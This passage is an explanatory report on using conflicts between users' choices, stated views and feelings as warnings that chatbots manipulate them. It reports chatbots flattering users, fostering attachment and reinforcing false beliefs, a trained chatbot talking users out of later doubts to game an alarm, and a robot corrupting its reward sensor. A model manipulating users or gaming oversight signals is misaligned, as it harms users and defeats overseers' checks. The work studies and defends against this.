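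The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues calculate that, compared with discussing policy with a relationship-avoiding chatbot, having emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking one put one extra person in this group for every 11 people. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies that the share of people in the group rose from roughly 18% to 27%. Warmth and emotional topics each had a smaller effect on their own, at one extra case per 23 people.

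"Wanting" here means the answers to the single weekly question about sadness, so it is a verbal report, not a measure of how much people used the chatbot. Each person gave at most four answers, and even a slight upward trend counted as wanting more. The average increase came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some may have been sad that a pleasant paid study was ending.

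The trial also measured behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, and they could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye, and they had reported more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 on the 100-point scale).

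But the goodbyes did not clearly confirm the effect of warmth. People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm chatbot but also fairly often to the coldest one, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was not significant. The odds of people saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as they were after one session in a separate study. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people can also say goodbye to be polite.

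The fall in liking may be due to fading novelty. Participants came to like the colder chatbots more over the same period, so general boredom with the study cannot be the whole explanation, but the novelty of a joking, affectionate machine could still have worn off. Kirk and colleagues note that declining excitement alongside growing attachment is not always a bad sign, since it also happens in good human relationships. They doubt that this explains their results, because participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer chatbots.

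Participants also showed little sign of a lasting benefit that might justify the attachment. They found relationship-seeking chatbots no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones. Their mood improved more after a conversation with a warmer chatbot, but this advantage shrank over the month, and warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

Repeated use can change people's reports even when a chatbot wasn't designed for companionship. In *How AI Companionship Develops* by Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to resemble their views of their own companions. A study therefore needs a comparison group to attribute a trend over time to a chatbot's design, like the people who used colder chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

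None of the chatbots in that trial learned from the participants, so the gap widened through use, not training. Training could still exploit the gap, because a developer who chose between versions after one conversation would see the warm chatbot's full 11-point lead, most of which was gone a month later. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 for warmth on the trial's scale from −1 to 1, and attachment peaked at a warmth of around 0.5. Training on short conversations would produce this trend, but developers may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

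## How reliable is disagreement as a warning, and what should follow one?

Disagreement between a person's choices, verbal reports and affect is a weak warning of manipulation, because manipulation is probably rare and harmless disagreements are common. Under plausible assumptions, more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Disagreement is still a good reason for a simple follow-up, such as repeating the question or asking again a week later, and different follow-ups help to identify different causes. But there will be no warning if influence has changed a person's choices, words and feelings together. The warning also becomes less reliable if developers train a system to avoid triggering it.

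### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot manipulates its user in 1% of conversations. An alarm compares the user's choices, verbal reports and affect, and fires in 60% of the manipulative conversations and 10% of the rest. The table shows the expected counts for 10,000 conversations.

| | Alarm fires | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
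| No manipulation | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 1,050 alarms, or about 6%, involve manipulation. The alarm is six times as likely to fire when there is manipulation as when there is none, and this factor is its likelihood ratio. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of manipulation start at 1 to 99, and an alarm raises them to 6 to 99. A second check with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise them to 60 to 99, or a probability of about 38%. As with pooling, this calculation is valid only if the two checks make independent errors. Two sentiment programs probably wouldn't, because they would tend to misread the same sarcastic comments.

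A check that confirms half of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 10. It would leave about 80 conversations, 30 of them manipulative, so the two checks together would miss 70 of the original 100 cases.

The results depend heavily on how common the problem is. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations. They found a moderate or severe risk of some kind of distortion in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. These figures measure risk rather than proven manipulation, but they indicate a realistic range for how common the problem is.

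| How common the problem is | After an alarm | After a second positive check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 6% | 38% |
| 8% | 34% | 84% |

An alarm in a conversation about a divorce therefore deserves more attention than the same alarm in a conversation about a spreadsheet.

The assumed likelihood ratio of 6 may be generous. Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing a conflict alarm in a month-long trial, where they looked for people who came to want a chatbot more while liking it less. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that this happened to roughly 25% of people with a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot and 21% of people with a cold one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.2, so the pattern provides almost no evidence about which chatbot a particular person used. Comparing emotional conversations with a warm chatbot against policy discussions with a cold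 one raises the ratio to about 1.5. The pattern might be better at detecting real manipulation, because a warm chatbot is not necessarily manipulative.

Conflict alarms are more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot than for judging single conversations. If an update doubled the rate of manipulation from 1% to 2%, the alarm in the example would fire in 11% of conversations instead of 10.5%. A developer could reliably detect that increase with about 60,000 conversations per version, which is not many for a popular chatbot. But the comparison assumes that harmless conflicts stay equally common, and a redesigned rating button could change how often they occur.

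### Influence that leaves no conflict

Disagreement between choices, verbal reports and affect can warn of influence only if the influence changes one of them more than another. It would therefore miss the Claude users who adopted a false belief, acted on it and stayed pleased with the chatbot.

People often follow manipulative suggestions without noticing the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants went along with flattering steering 77% of the time and flagged it 4% of the time. They noticed a chatbot presenting itself as human-like more often, 14% of the time, but still complied 73% of the time. Participants who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to comply and less likely to report noticing manipulation. These comparisons were exploratory, and the compliance rates include people who would have made the same choice anyway. The results still suggest that the absence of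 a complaint is poor evidence that a person wasn't manipulated.

Long conversations can also strengthen a false belief without producing a conflict. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues saw a moderate or severe risk of reality distortion, Claude rarely invented falsehoods and more often endorsed what users already suspected. Users then asked for more confirmation and built on each answer, but few tested their beliefs against reality. Most groups of such conversations became more extreme as they went on.

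Suppose that half of all manipulation in the earlier example moves every channel together. The alarm then fires in those cases only at the background rate of 10%, so its overall detection rate falls from 60% to 35%, and the chance that an alarm is correct falls from 6% to about 3%. The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring, since it lowers the probability of manipulation only from 1% to 0.7%. The cases the alarm misses may be the most serious, because the person has no doubts left.

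### When the alarm becomes a training target

Penalising a chatbot whenever a user's choices, verbal reports and affect disagree may not prevent manipulation. The chatbot could remove the disagreement by giving better answers, but it could also do so by persuading the user to be satisfied with bad ones.

In the invented example below, the training score is the immediate rating minus the gap between that rating and a later one.

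| What the chatbot does | Immediate rating | Later rating | Training score | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a better answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flatters the user and talks them out of later doubts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With the penalty, the better answer scores higher than simple flattery, as the developer intended. But the chatbot that also controls the later rating scores highest, and its user benefits least.

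Nobody appears to have tested this with a conflict alarm, but Williams and colleagues observed something similar when they used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of training data. In two of their four settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had judged harmless. They tried several versions of the filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale, and none was clearly best.

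Developers should therefore keep the alarm out of the training reward and use it only to check the finished system. Even then, a team that keeps adjusting a chatbot until the alarm stops firing is selecting for chatbots that avoid setting it off. Changing the follow-up questions occasionally and reserving some checks for rare audits would slow this selection.

### When cross-checking can reveal corrupted feedback

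In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues (2017) show mathematically when extra evidence can expose false feedback. They study a system that learns by trial and error from a reward signal, and distinguish the true reward in each situation from the reward the system observes. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

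If any reading could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot solve the problem. It might distrust the shower reading and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading could be the false one. Everitt and colleagues prove that every strategy's worst-case shortfall from the best strategy is then at least half that of the worst strategy.

Knowing that only a few situations give false readings does not help enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two potentially corrupt situations in which even a Bayesian learner that treats each reading only as evidence settles on the wrong one. With 100 potentially corrupt situations, it would lose 99% of the available reward. A chatbot trained only on ratings from the end of its own conversations has the same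 problem, because a flattering conversation can inflate the only rating it gets.

The remedy is to collect evidence about one situation from within another, which the paper calls decoupling. Suppose Alice uses a plain assistant one week and a flattering one the next. Each assistant is either useful (1) or not (0), and at most one week distorts her judgement. The table adapts a two-state example from the paper.

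| What Alice rates | Her ratings (plain, flattering) | What could be true |
|---|---|---|
| Each assistant during its own week | 0, 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Both assistants in both weeks, using sample answers | 0, 1 each week | (0, 1) only |

With only one rating per assistant, Alice can't rule out that the flattering assistant is useless and that its charm distorted her rating. With ratings of both assistants from both weeks, she can, because her ratings from the week with the plain assistant led to the same verdict and at most one week's ratings can be wrong. If the two verdicts had differed, she would know only that one of them was wrong, and a third set of ratings would show which.

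The general result requires three conditions:

- At most q situations corrupt the readings taken in them, and all other readings are exactly right.
- The learner can observe each reward either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q different situations.
- The learner can reach all of these situations.

The learner can then trust the safe reading or take a majority vote, since at most q votes are wrong. If at most one situation may be corrupt, three votes are enough.

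The theorem is about the number of situations rather than the number of channels, which matters for a conflict alarm. Alice's click, star rating and smile at the end of one flattering conversation all come from the same situation, which may have corrupted all three. Asking her one question in three different weeks could therefore protect better than recording three channels at once. An evaluation away from the chatbot, with time to think and access to the facts, comes closest to a safe situation.

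Real feedback does not meet the conditions exactly. People's honest answers vary, so a single disagreement does not prove that a situation is corrupt. If Alice overrates flattery every week, her ratings will agree with each other and the vote will confirm her mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) turns the idea into a training method in which the system takes one action but receives feedback on another. If the action taken inflates the supervisor's approval, the inflated score goes to the other action, so training doesn't reward the system for causing the inflation. This would work less well for a chatbot if users are swayed just by reading the answer they are evaluating.

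If no extra evidence is available, a system can instead pursue the reward less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, which picks at random among all options with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If good options are plentiful, the long-run loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward when at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, and at most 19% when up to 1% are. A recommender could similarly choose at random among its top videos, so that no single overrated style dominates the feed.

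### Clicks meant as instructions

Some conflicts arise because people change their behavior when they know an algorithm is tracking it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty described deliberately ignoring or swiping past posts to change what they would see next, 19 described starting new searches for this reason, and 14 described deliberate clicks. In the paper's opening example, a student quickly skips videos she usually enjoys, hoping for something different.

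If she also says that she likes those videos, her words conflict with her choice even though she is neither confused nor manipulated. She is describing her taste when she says she likes them, but she skips them to influence what her feed shows her. A learner that pools the two signals will underestimate how much she likes the videos, and one that treats the conflict as a sign of manipulation will raise a false alarm.

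The same action can also mean different things. One participant swiped past uninteresting posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she thought many such marks might stop the posts from reaching people who needed them. Other participants searched for something once and found their feeds full of it long after they had lost interest.

An experiment confirms that such steering changes behaviour. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and controlled which songs it played. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants told that it mainly used listening time. People also behaved differently when promised personalised recommendations, which suggests that they were trying to improve those recommendations and not just following a hint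 from the researchers. Nearly half said they steered algorithms in everyday life, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

A platform could test for steering by telling a randomly chosen group that their clicks during one session will not affect future recommendations, and keeping that promise. If their choices match what they say more closely, steering explains part of the conflict. The platform could also ask people directly whether they are steering, or provide a "fewer like this for now" button so that they don't have to skip things they enjoy.

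### Matching the follow-up to the cause

The table pairs each follow-up with the cause it is best at identifying and a suitable response.

| Follow-up | Revealing result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | Answers vary with no pattern | Noise | Pool, with weights based on the measured reliability |
| Reword it or change the order | The answer changes with the wording | No settled preference | Exclude the answers and rewrite the question |
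| Ask again later | Words and choices both move to a new position and stay there | A change of mind | Give priority to the newer evidence |
| Say that clicks won't affect the feed | Choices move towards the person's words | Deliberate steering | Give priority to words about taste, and use clicks to adjust the feed |
| Remove the system's influence for a time | The conflict shrinks more than in a comparison group | Influence by the system | Exclude the affected feedback and send serious cases to human review |
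| Consult a channel never used in training | It contradicts the channels used in training | Influence or a shared bias | Send to human review, and give the new channel priority on questions of fact |

Repeating and rewording the questions should come first because these steps check for the most common causes of disagreement. If both the choice and the verbal report stay consistent, the more demanding follow-ups become worthwhile.

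Rewording can also test the chatbot. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users recognised sycophancy because the chatbot's answers changed with the framing of the question. A monitoring system could test for this by presenting the same dispute once from each side. If the chatbot supports whoever is asking, the user's approval is weak evidence that its advice was good.

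A later question should come after the first impression has faded, and its wording also matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of helpfulness stayed stable while the warm chatbots became less engaging, so asking only about helpfulness would have missed the change.

Removing the system's influence is the most direct test, but the results can be hard to interpret. Three of the people interviewed by Li, Kuo and colleagues switched off personalised recommendations and later switched them back on. One, who had worried about data collection, used the app much less without personalisation and switched it back on because targeted recommendations saved him time. Someone with a compulsive habit might also switch it back on and give a similar reason. A platform would learn more by randomly assigning volunteers to a neutral version for a few weeks and asking them about it both during and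 after that period.

A channel outside training could be the outcome of a purchase, an expert's check of a claim or a survey run by another team. It stays useful only while it is separate from training. If a developer starts rewarding good survey results, the survey becomes another training channel.

One follow-up will rarely be decisive. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, regret was about 2.8 times as common with the misleading chatbot as with the more honest one. A likelihood ratio of 2.8 would raise the 6% in the earlier example to only 14%. A developer may therefore need several independent follow-ups to reach a ratio of 10.

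### Existing systems

A search of published work up to 2026 found no deployed system that treats conflict between a person's choices, verbal reports and affect as a warning of manipulation and then chooses a follow-up to identify the cause. Companies may run such checks without publishing them.

The nearest match is *TRACE* (2026), which looks for dissatisfaction in conversations with AI agents. It uses explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down or a failed tool, and implicit ones, such as frustrated language or a repeated question. It multiplies the confidence for each signal by a weight of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5 and takes the highest result. It then searches for the cause if that result is at least 0.7 or if the session contains any explicit signal.

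This design combines channels but does not check whether they conflict. A strong implicit signal detected with 90% confidence scores 0.72, which is enough to escalate the session. Praise from the same user would not change the score, because the list contains only signs of dissatisfaction. A conflict detector would flag a frustrated message followed by a thumbs-up for follow-up to find out which one reflected the user's opinion.

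### Cost and privacy

If a person takes ten minutes to read a conversation, reviewing all 1,050 alarms in the earlier example would take 175 hours. A second automatic check would leave 80 alarms, which would take about 13 hours. A service with 100 million conversations a day, a scale that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 10 million alarms a day, and about 800,000 would remain after the second check. People could read only a sample and the most serious cases.

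The right threshold depends on the consequences of acting. Leaving a flagged conversation out of training does little harm to its user, so a 6% chance of manipulation may be enough to justify it. But excluding every flagged conversation would also discard feedback from people who steer their feeds or have mixed feelings, and the system would serve them worse. Interrupting someone with a warning needs stronger evidence. At 6%, there are 16.5 false alarms for every real case, so a warning has to help a manipulated person at least 16.5 times as much as it bothers anyone else. At 38%, the required ratio is less than 2.

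Better checks also require more personal data. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they usually could not see whether someone later acted on Claude's advice or regretted it. Asking people again later means linking their answers over time, and those most at risk may have revealed the most. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and higher with the warmer chatbots.

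A developer can reduce the intrusion by asking volunteers, storing a short answer instead of the whole conversation, and deleting the link between answers after comparing them. Comparing whole versions of a system is even less intrusive, since randomly chosen users can each answer one anonymous question.

### Is it paternalistic to check?

One objection is that developers should not second-guess people who say they are happy. People may enjoy flattery, change their minds for reasons they don't care to explain, or want a chatbot to write their messages. Treating them as possible victims of manipulation is insulting, and a company could use "manipulation" as an excuse to ignore preferences it dislikes.

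Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern. They hold that each person must discover their values for themselves, and they warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned". They add that relying on someone else's judgement is not necessarily harmful.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues strengthen the objection. When the researchers let a chatbot trained on user approval write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Even so, a system's belief that it is acting for someone's good is a poor reason to let it overrule them, and the system under suspicion should not interpret the conflict.

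The best reply is that a follow-up asks the person instead of deciding for them. If Alice says she enjoys a flattering assistant, and still says so after a few weeks with a plain one, the developer should accept her answer. The developer can also limit what the system learns from doubtful feedback without limiting what Alice can do. Ignoring the conflict isn't neutral either, because training on her clicks already gives them priority over what she says.

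This reply works less well when someone holds a dangerous false belief and rejects every check. Sharma and colleagues think that for people in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment. In such cases a trained person should decide whether to step in, based on the danger, whether or not the person's choices, verbal reports and affect disagree.
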